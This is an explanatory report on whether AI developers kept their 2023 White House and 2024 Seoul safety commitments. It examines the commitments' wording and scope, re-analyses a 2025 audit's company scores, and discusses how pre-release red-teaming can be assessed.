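# Did AI companies keep their 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul safety commitments?

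## What the companies promised, and who signed

In 2023 and 2024, most leading AI developers made two sets of voluntary safety promises to governments. Seven American companies agreed to the first set, eight commitments to the White House, on 21 July 2023, and nine more had joined by the end of July 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. "Frontier" AI means, roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT. The governments of South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the summit and secured the signatures. Four more companies signed in February 2025.

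Neither set of commitments was law. The Biden administration wanted an immediate way to address the risks while it made a longer push for legislation in Congress, as the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...* (2023). The 26 companies that signed ranged from a chip maker to small start-ups, and they did not all promise the same things, so judging them has to start with the wording.

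### The eight White House commitments

The companies' eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) fall into three groups, restated below in plain words.

Safety

1. Red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

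Security

3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws, for example by paying for reports.

Trust

5. Develop ways for people to tell whether audio or images came from an AI system, such as watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate.
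7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build frontier AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously or to find out what harm it could enable. The July signatories agreed to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of giving a model tools or control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, so finding no danger does not show that the danger is low.

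Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They determine how it responds, so anyone who copies them has the model. Under commitment 3, the companies agreed to restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment.

In Commitment 6, the companies promised to publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model release within scope. Developers now usually call this report a system card or model card. It had to include the safety evaluations the companies ran (including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as they could responsibly publish the results), the limitations that affect appropriate use, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

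Some of the commitments are easier to check than others. A reader can check whether a company published a report with a given model, but there is no obvious point at which a company has "prioritized" research enough or "worked toward" information sharing for long enough. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before scoring any company, because the original wording gave no criteria for deciding when a company had done what it promised.

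### Three rounds of signing and two scope clauses

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". Apple was the last to sign, on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

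Between July and September 2023, the administration kept the eight headline commitments but changed which models they applied to. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the benchmarks. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead used the most advanced model that the signing company itself had produced as the benchmark.

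Five of the eight commitments depend on the scope clause: red-teaming, weight security, flaw reporting, labelling of AI content and public reports. If a company releases a model that beats its previous best but still trails the leading models, the September wording requires a red-team exercise and a public report, while the July wording may require neither.

It is unclear which models the July commitments cover, because the word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the signatories owe these duties for every later model stronger than GPT-4, which now includes many models. If the frontier moves with time, they owe them only for a model that beats everything on the market, so a strong model that comes second is excluded. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, read the clause as applying to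 "the next generation" of models, which does not resolve the ambiguity. The September wording excludes cheaper or smaller models that a company releases alongside its flagship, however many people use them.

The September text was also softer in places. Its signatories had to attend to the five red-teaming areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and could limit testing and information sharing to what privacy law and their contracts allowed. In a new sentence, they also recognised that companies with different roles in AI development have different responsibilities. This had a practical basis, since several of the September companies mainly build products on other developers' models. Wang and colleagues also thought some commitments were a poor fit for some signatories. They gave the example of the promise to secure model weights, which companies that largely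 do not develop models had also made. The White House did not state which of the two scope clauses Apple had accepted, and nothing in the September document indicates that the first seven companies moved to the new one.

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the July commitments on labelling covered sound and images but not text. The companies had also agreed on no principles for deciding when to release model weights openly, a question on which Meta and most of the others differed. Ee and O'Brien found no explanation of how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find through testing that a model was dangerous, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking the letter of the commitments.

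### The eight Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories addressed that last gap by agreeing to decide in advance how much risk was too much, and to stop if they could not stay below that level. Each company was to set this out in a safety framework, a published policy on how it would assess and respond to severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had proposed such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

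The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups eight commitments, numbered I to VIII, under three outcomes.

Outcome 1 is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively, and commitments I to V belong to it:

- I. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking account of outside evaluations where appropriate.
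- II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to crossing them.
- III. Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds.
- IV. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it.
- V. Keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

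Outcome 2 is accountability:

- VI. Adhere to commitments I to V, and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources which that requires.

Outcome 3 is transparency toward outsiders, including governments:

- VII. Tell the public how they are carrying out commitments I to VI, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information.
- VIII. Explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework.

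The most demanding promise is in commitment IV, where the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds. The UK government put this near the top of its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, particularly welcomed this promise but added that regulation would have to accompany it.

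The strength of this promise depends on commitment II, under which each company sets its own risk thresholds. A threshold can be a level of capability. Anthropic, for instance, set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A company that sets its thresholds very high, or words them so vaguely that nobody can tell whether a model has crossed them, will never have to stop. The drafters did not set any thresholds themselves, but they seem to have seen this problem. They required companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They also wrote that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold.

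The deadline was firmer, since companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. Companies could change their approach later as the science developed, but they promised to say so publicly and give reasons. Rewriting a framework is therefore not a breach in itself, but doing so without telling the public would be.

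The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This includes a model that only equals the best, which a strict reading of the July 2023 clause would exclude. A developer well behind the leaders could argue that none of its models counts. It would be harder to argue that it did not have to publish a framework, since the UK government announced that the companies "will each publish" one.

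### Who signed both

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are in the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

The UK government added four companies to its official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. They joined three days before the opening of the Paris summit, which was the deadline for frameworks.

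| | Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul, added February 2025 | Not in the Seoul set |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | | |
| White House, September 2023 | Cohere, IBM | Nvidia | Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House, July 2024 | | | Apple |
| Not in the White House set | G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI | |

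Ten companies signed both sets of commitments. Six signed only the White House set, and it would be wrong to mark Apple or Adobe, which are among them, down for having no risk thresholds, because they never promised any. Another ten signed only in Seoul, but the Seoul text contains a version of the White House list. In its preamble, the signatories "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", including the eight White House items in the same order: red-teaming, information sharing, protection of unreleased weights, flaw reporting, labelling, public reports, research on societal risks and work on the world's greatest challenges. xAI and Mistral therefore accepted these duties in outline, although they never signed the White House commitments.

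The Seoul preamble gives each White House item a single clause, without the detail that makes the White House version checkable. It mentions red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" but not the five areas, and information sharing without saying with whom. Its clause on public reports omits the required contents, including the discussion of fairness and bias. If OpenAI published a system card with no section on bias for a model within scope, the White House text would support a complaint, but an assessor could not call the same omission by xAI a breach of the Seoul text.

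### No monitor and no penalty

Neither set of commitments created a body to check whether companies kept their promises, or a penalty for breaking them. The Associated Press noted the day the White House commitments were announced that some of them called for outside oversight of AI systems but lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Wang and colleagues consider the key design flaw of the White House commitments to be the lack of a mechanism for monitoring them or informing the public about progress.

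The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to enforce the commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has treated a company's failure to keep its public promises as one. This general power predates the commitments and provides no routine check on whether companies keep them. Someone would first have to show that a company had broken a promise whose terms are often loose.

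The Seoul signatories went somewhat further toward accountability by promising to report on themselves. But commitment VII has exceptions, and each company decides when they apply. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted this limit at the time, and that companies were still expected to share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as governments. The public cannot easily tell whether they did. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. With no official monitor, outsiders largely have to make that judgment from what they can see.

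### Three questions for each promise

An outsider can put the same three questions to every promise in either set.

1. Is there a public act that fits the words?
2. Does the act serve the purpose of the promise?
3. Did the company's later conduct match?

A company has shown substantive compliance if the answer to all three questions is yes, meaning that it fulfilled the promise's purpose and continued to act accordingly. Compliance is nominal if the company did something that fits the promise's wording but does not achieve its purpose, either because the act was too limited or because the company did not follow through. Where there is no public evidence that a company kept a promise, the finding is "no compliance shown".

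Flaw reporting illustrates the difference between nominal and substantive compliance. Under commitment 4 of the White House text, companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding software faults. In its September 2023 announcement, the White House said that some problems survive until after release and that good reporting allows companies to find and fix them quickly. In mid-2024 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the language was vague enough for a bounty to comply even if it left out many problems with the models themselves. Transformer reported that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment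 but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Such programmes are nominal compliance. Compliance is substantive if a company pays for reports of jailbreaks and other dangerous behaviour and then acts on them. A company that has announced no programme has shown no compliance.

The assessor should take each commitment's purpose from the documents, not from their own view of good safety practice. Otherwise the second question would test whether the company did everything the assessor wanted. Finding the purpose is fairly easy for most of the White House commitments, because the text or the accompanying fact sheet gives a reason for each. The third question has some support in the Seoul text, where commitment VI is to adhere to the first five. A company that published a careful framework but released a model without running the tests described in it would fail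 on the third question.

"No compliance shown" means that evidence of compliance is missing, not that the company broke its word. Wang and colleagues stress that only one of the White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to make anything public. A company may guard its model weights very well and have sound security reasons for not describing how. Silence counts more against a Seoul signatory, because it promised public transparency about its thresholds and safeguards, subject to the exceptions. Direct evidence that a company did the opposite of what it promised is a separate and more serious finding than missing evidence.

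The three questions don't cover whether the promise changed anything. OpenAI had adopted the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, the year before the Seoul summit. The UK government's announcement allowed for this by asking companies for frameworks "where they have not done so already". OpenAI can take credit for keeping that promise, but it is much less clear that the summit contributed to the framework.

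## Scoring the White House commitments company by company

Two publications checked on the White House commitments in July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven how they had carried out each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, her article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) reported evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, and less evidence of information sharing, flaw reporting and public reports. Her evidence was mostly the companies' own brief replies, with comments from outside researchers.

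Transformer relied on critics such as Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed developers' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments but often doing so weakly, as with the bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI's bug bounty excluded all problems with its models, according to Transformer. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the White House text. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did test its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

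Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, complained that even when companies said they had red-teamed thoroughly, outsiders didn't know what the companies had tested for or what they had found.

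The two reviews found useful cases, but neither assessed every company on the same detailed questions, and both focused on the July 2023 signatories. The nine companies that signed later had received little scrutiny.

### How the 2025 audit worked

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies 0 or 1 on each of 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. They took each indicator from a passage in the commitments, with between two and seven per commitment. In commitment 7, for example, the companies agreed to empower their trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children, which gave four indicators.

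They accepted as evidence only what a company had deliberately published about itself by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses because they thought it fairer to let each company control its own score by deciding what to publish. The drawback is that evidence against a company could not lower its score, so the Washington Post's account of the GPT-4o tests would not have counted. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming based on its announcement of a network of outside testers and the system card for a later model, o1.

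The researchers first collected the obvious documents for each company, such as blog posts, technical reports, system cards and usage policies. They then asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it returned. Finally, they sorted everything by company and indicator. They reviewed hundreds of documents but do not claim to have found every relevant one, since companies take pages down or put them where they are hard to find on their websites.

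For indicators about a particular model, Wang and colleagues judged each company by its flagship at the end of 2024. They used o1 for OpenAI, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Llama 3.3 for Meta. Two of their choices are questionable. They used Gemini 1.0 for Google, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 during 2024. For Microsoft they used Phi-4, a small model that was never meant to compete with the most powerful ones. Microsoft had accepted the July 2023 scope clause, under which it had arguably not promised to publish anything about Phi-4. By judging every company on its own best model, Wang and colleagues in effect applied the broader September scope clause to all sixteen.

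Two of the four authors scored every company independently and recorded a source and a quotation for each decision. They wrote the detailed criteria while scoring and refined them where they disagreed. Their first scores matched in 363 of the 480 cases (75.6%), and all four authors settled the other 117 in discussion.

They call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. About half the final scores are 1s, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is roughly 0.5 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Statisticians usually call that moderate. The 117 disputed scores average about seven per company, and the four highest-scoring companies are only one point apart from each other, so a different outcome in a few of those discussions would have changed their order.

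### One indicator, from wording to score

Wang and colleagues had to decide much for themselves when they turned the commitments into scoring criteria. In commitment 6, for example, the companies promised to report "the safety evaluations conducted". To meet the criterion for safety evaluations, a company had to publish evaluations aimed at severe risks, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or child safety. Tests for toxic language and bias were not enough.

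They then applied the criterion to each company's flagship model. Meta got the point because the Llama 3.3 model card covers cybersecurity, child safety and CBRN risks. Microsoft did not, because its technical report on Phi-4 gives safety results but none for CBRN. IBM and Nvidia lost the point for the same reason. Cohere lost it because its safety tests covered only toxicity and bias. Apple scored 0 even though it had published human ratings of harmful outputs and its model's response rate to adversarial prompts.

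The criterion is sensible because the commitment mentions dangerous capabilities, but it is stricter than the wording, which requires a company to report only the evaluations it conducted. If Microsoft never tested Phi-4 for CBRN risks, it may still have met this requirement by publishing every safety evaluation it ran. The missing test would then be a red-teaming failure under commitment 1.

Stability AI also scored 0 on this indicator, but because no safety evaluations were found at all. A company scores 0 if it published something that fell short or if it published nothing, even if it did the work privately. A 0 can therefore mean nominal compliance or no demonstrated compliance, and an assessor has to read the written reason to tell which.

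A score of 1 is ambiguous too, because the audit awarded points for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. The audit notes that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse, but Meta kept the point. The audit therefore measures whether a company has publicly done something that fits the commitment's wording and, in part, whether that act serves the commitment's purpose. It hardly measures whether the company's later conduct matched the commitment.

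### What the companies scored

The first column of figures below gives each company's published score from the October 2025 conference version of the paper by Wang and colleagues. The other two columns are recalculated from the paper's detailed results. One removes points that some companies received for labelling audio and images even though their flagship models produce neither. The other averages each company's results on the eight commitments, so that each commitment counts equally.

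| Company | Published score | Without default labelling points | Average of the eight commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25/30 (83%) | same | 85% |
| Anthropic | 24/30 (80%) | 20/26 (77%) | 77% |
| Google | 23/30 (77%) | same | 72% |
| Microsoft | 22/30 (73%) | same | 74% |
| Amazon | 20/30 (67%) | same | 61% |
| Meta | 20/30 (67%) | same | 63% |
| IBM | 16/30 (53%) | 12/26 (46%) | 44% |
| Nvidia | 15/30 (50%) | 11/26 (42%) | 42% |
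| Salesforce | 15/30 (50%) | 11/26 (42%) | 44% |
| Cohere | 13/30 (43%) | 9/26 (35%) | 35% |
| Adobe | 11/30 (37%) | same | 35% |
| Inflection | 11/30 (37%) | 7/26 (27%) | 33% |
| Palantir | 11/30 (37%) | 7/26 (27%) | 31% |
| Scale AI | 11/30 (37%) | 7/26 (27%) | 32% |
| Stability AI | 11/30 (37%) | same | 30% |
| Apple | 4/30 (13%) | same | 11% |

No company earned every point. OpenAI missed five: detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, reporting appropriate uses, empowering a trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic missed six, including three under commitment 8, which covers using AI to address society's greatest challenges.

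Apple earned points only for joining a government-backed consortium, describing what its models can do, and publishing research on safety and privacy. It had signed five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it. Some of Apple's zeros also reflect a lack of detail. It scored 0 on all three red-teaming indicators after saying it had red-teamed its models with internal and external participants but not which risks the red-teaming covered.

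Scores divide most clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, 69% to 45%.

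The six Forum members probably scored higher because they are large developers of the kind of model the White House had in mind, with staff to test the models and write system cards, rather than because joining the Forum made them keep their promises. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the July group, whose business practices they think fit the commitments better. Membership did earn points directly, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, one on sharing information with other companies and one on belonging to a body that shares information about risks. But leaving those two out narrows the gap by only three or four percentage points.

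Of the seven companies that signed in July 2023, only Inflection was not a Forum member, so it is the only company that can help separate early signing from membership. It scored 37%, the same as four of the September signatories. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early mattered in itself.

The results also differ widely between commitments. The averages below come from the preprint that Wang and colleagues revised in September 2025.

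| Commitment | Indicators | Average | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Model weight security | 3 | 17% | 0 | 11 |
| 4. Flaw reporting | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| 5. Labelling AI content | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| 6. Public reports | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
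| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |

Some points were easy to earn. All sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, which they have strong commercial reasons to do. All sixteen also got a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards, because they had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the government's standards agency set up. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the points for red-teaming all the listed risks and for sharing non-public information with government.

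The low average for weight security is the weakest evidence of poor conduct, because companies have security reasons not to disclose their protections. The paper accepts this but points out that each of the three indicators had been met publicly by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. Secrecy is a poorer excuse for the zeros on flaw reporting, since a bounty works only if outsiders know about it.

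### Reworking the numbers

The published averages do not all agree. The overall average is 52% in the preprint's abstract and on the conference's web page, 53% on the preprint's web page, 54% in the conference abstract and 53.3% in the body of the conference paper. The preprint's text gives Anthropic 83%, Microsoft 83% and Google 80%, but its results table works out at 80%, 73% and 77% respectively. The conference paper has the corrected figures.

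Most of the remaining confusion comes from Palantir's score. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the eleven companies with zero for weight security, but in their explanations for each company they give it all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. The sixteen companies together earned 8 of 48 possible points for weight security (17%) if Palantir gets zero, or 11 (23%) if it gets three. The conference version reports 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results.

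Palantir has no frontier weights to protect, so neither giving it the default points for weight security nor giving it zero makes much sense. Without Palantir, the average for weight security is 8 of 45, or 18%. The choice matters more to Palantir's overall score, which would rise from 37% to 47% with the default points. It also affects the overall average. The company scores listed in the conference version add up to 252 of 480 points, or 52.5%, while the published 53.3% requires 256. Palantir's three default points account for most of that four-point difference.

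The same problem affects the labelling commitment on a larger scale. Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI each received all four labelling points because their flagship models did not generate audio or images. The paper acknowledges that many companies met these indicators only by default, but it still includes the 32 points in the totals. If they are removed from both the points earned and the points available, Inflection falls from 11/30 to 7/26, because over a third of its points came from a promise that did not apply to its flagship. Anthropic goes from 24/30 to 20/26, level with Google at 77%. The average across all companies drops to just under half.

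Labelling still scores well after this correction. The eight companies whose models generate audio or images earned 27 of 32 points, or 84%. Six got full marks, Stability AI did not get the point for audio, and Apple scored 0 on all four points. Apple had said it would label AI-generated images but had given no evidence of doing so.

The ranking also depends on how much each commitment counts. Public reports make up seven of the 30 indicators and flaw reporting two, because the White House wrote more clauses about reports. If each commitment counts equally, Microsoft overtakes Google and Meta overtakes Amazon. Leaving out commitment 8, which has little to do with the safety of models, puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 24 points to 23, out of 27.

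Wang and colleagues seem to have misread the commitment on flaw reporting. Under commitment 4, a company can either set up a new bounty or extend an existing one, but they scored these as two separate indicators and asked for both. Google lost a point because it expanded its existing programme instead of setting up a new one. Inflection set up a new programme but lost a point because it had no existing one to expand. Both companies scored 50%.

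If either is enough, eight of the sixteen companies met the literal terms of commitment 4, and the average for that commitment rises from 34% to 50%. Google's average across the eight commitments rises from 72% to 78%, just above Anthropic's. None of these recalculations brings any of the other ten companies near the top six. But they change the order within the top six so easily that OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic and Anthropic's lead over Google are not meaningful.

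OpenAI's full marks for flaw reporting are also open to doubt. Wang and colleagues credit the company with expanding its bug bounty to include problems with its models, citing its 2023 announcement of the programme. But Transformer reported in July 2024 that the programme excluded such problems, and a 2023 announcement cannot show that OpenAI changed the rules after that. The two assessments agree on self-replication. Neither Microsoft nor Meta received the point for covering all the listed risks, partly because Wang and colleagues found no sign that either company tested for self-replication.

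### How evenly the criteria were applied

Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, and these reasons show that they did not always treat companies alike. They gave OpenAI 0 for reporting its model's limitations because they found the o1 system card not comprehensive enough, though it discusses a number of safety problems. Cohere got the point for listing the languages its model supports, and Google got it for a short section at the end of a technical report. Meta got 0 for reporting societal risks because its model card covered CBRN, cybersecurity and child safety but not fairness or bias. OpenAI got that point for assessing CBRN risks and the effects on different occupations, which should not have been enough by the reasoning applied to Meta. OpenAI may have deserved the point for other reasons, but the published explanation does not include them.

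Companies earned the point for external red-teaming more easily by joining a public event than by arranging their own tests. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI received it for taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce had run two external exercises and IBM had hired an outside firm to test its Granite model, but both scored 0 because they gave too little detail. The commitment was to red-team every major release within scope, but the flagship models on which Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI were judged came out in 2024, so participants in the 2023 event could not have tested them.

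Some of the paper's evidence does not match the model or period being assessed. For Google's appropriate and inappropriate uses, the paper describes documents about Gemini but cites a model card and a usage policy for Gemma, Google's separate family of open models. Google may well have published equivalent documents for Gemini. The paper also lists several web pages, including those on Amazon's and Microsoft's bounty programmes, as accessed on 24 May 2025, nearly five months after the cut-off. Companies can edit such pages at any time, so anyone repeating the assessment should save dated copies.

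More importantly, several points reward things companies did before they made the commitments. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a task force announced in 2019. Both of Meta's points under commitment 8, for a climate partnership and a university course on deep learning, rest on pages from 2022. Without those two points, Meta would have 18 of 30, or 60%. Continuing to do something counts as keeping a promise to do it, but these points cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. The paper notes this problem and recommends that companies report what they did differently after signing.

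The audit is still useful despite these faults. Some inconsistency was almost inevitable in 480 decisions based on vague wording, and outsiders can find it only because the audit includes the reasoning behind its scores. A single indicator, read with its written explanation, is good evidence of what a company had disclosed by the end of 2024. The totals are good enough to separate the six leading companies from the rest, but not for much finer comparisons. They also come from a single round of measurement that is now almost two years old.

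### What the companies said about themselves

Half of the 16 signatories had published some account of how they were meeting the commitments. Wang and colleagues list all seven companies that signed in July 2023 but only one of the nine that signed later, Salesforce. Meta's and Microsoft's accounts were updates for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, four months after they signed. Amazon, OpenAI and Salesforce published theirs in 2024.

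The paper found that such accounts were often general and lacked proof. In one, a company said that it was "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards" for unreleased models and taking part in industry events, which does little more than repeat the promise. The paper also disputed some companies' claims to have met a commitment.

Meta claimed to have fulfilled commitment 2, on information sharing, by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this only toward commitment 6, on public reporting, because they required information sharing to go beyond what anyone could read. The White House text does not state this requirement explicitly, but their reading is better, since commitment 2 would add almost nothing if a public report satisfied both. Meta still earned three of the four information-sharing points through its memberships of the Frontier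 Model Forum and the government-backed consortium.

Salesforce claimed credit under commitment 4 for a bug bounty programme meant to prevent AI-powered cyber threats. It received none, because it had not said that the programme covered its own AI systems. The wording leaves less room for argument here, since commitment 4 is about bounties for flaws in AI models, not for flaws in ordinary software that attackers might exploit with AI. The published evidence did not show that Salesforce had complied.

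Salesforce also reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises. Wang and colleagues gave no point for these either, because they found no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, the areas named in the commitment. This case is harder to judge, because the number of exercises suggests real effort and Salesforce might have earned the point by adding a sentence on what its testers had looked for.

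In December 2024, staff at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked Amazon for a statement on its progress for a planned report on all the signatories (correspondence published by the Brennan Center, 2025). Amazon had signed the commitments seventeen months earlier and had already published its own progress update.

Wang and colleagues single out Anthropic's tracking page as the best example of self-reporting. The page lists every voluntary commitment Anthropic has made, along with the company's actions on each. Where commitments overlap, as the White House and Seoul ones do on risk assessment, the page shows which actions Anthropic counts toward both. This saves assessors much of the searching and makes particular claims easier to dispute.

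The page remains Anthropic's own account. According to the paper, it does not establish whether the company met the paper's standard or any standard the White House had in mind. Anthropic received full marks for public reports but scored 0 on all three indicators for society's greatest challenges. Its educational courses on using Claude earned no credit on one of these because, in the paper's assessment, they were not aimed at students, workers or a broader public.

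## Testing models before release

Companies averaged 35% for red-teaming in the 2024 audit, which gave them points for disclosing that they had tested for the right risks. Such disclosures are not enough to judge a single release, because a company can test for every risk on the list and still learn very little. The White House presented the red-teaming promise as a way to make AI products safe before the public could use them. Testing can do that only if it can find a danger while the company still has time to act on it.

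An assessor needs five facts about a release: which risks the company tested for, who ran the tests, how long they had, which version of the model they used, and whether the results could have changed the decision to release. The White House commitment covers only the risks and the testers, who must come from both inside and outside the company. It sets no minimum time and doesn't say which version they must test, so a company that gives outsiders two days with an unfinished model can still say it kept the promise.

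### What to check in a system card

An assessor can check whether a company's system card covers each of the five areas in the July 2023 White House commitments: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-copying and societal harms. If the company has published nothing on an area, the finding is "no compliance shown". In 2024, neither Microsoft nor Meta had published anything on self-copying.

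A test can also be correctly labeled and still not show how dangerous a model is. For example, a model may answer exam questions about viruses correctly but be no help to someone trying to grow one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had outside experts grade seven developers, and one reviewer complained that companies usually leave out the reasoning that connects a test to the risk. Without that reasoning, a test meets the commitment only in name. A more direct method is a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. Anthropic was the only one of the seven that had run such a trial for biological risks.

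A company's own staff know the model best, but they work for the people who want to release it. The Future of Life Institute asks whether independent, unaffiliated experts had meaningful access before release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A company complies only nominally if it thanks "external experts" in a model card without saying who they were or what they could examine.

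Companies increasingly sell models as agents, which combine a model with software that lets it carry out tasks, so it matters whether testers examined the model alone or the whole agent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warned in October 2026 that testers who examine only the model may miss the effect of that software, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). With better software, a weaker model could outperform a stronger one. Solaiman also said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

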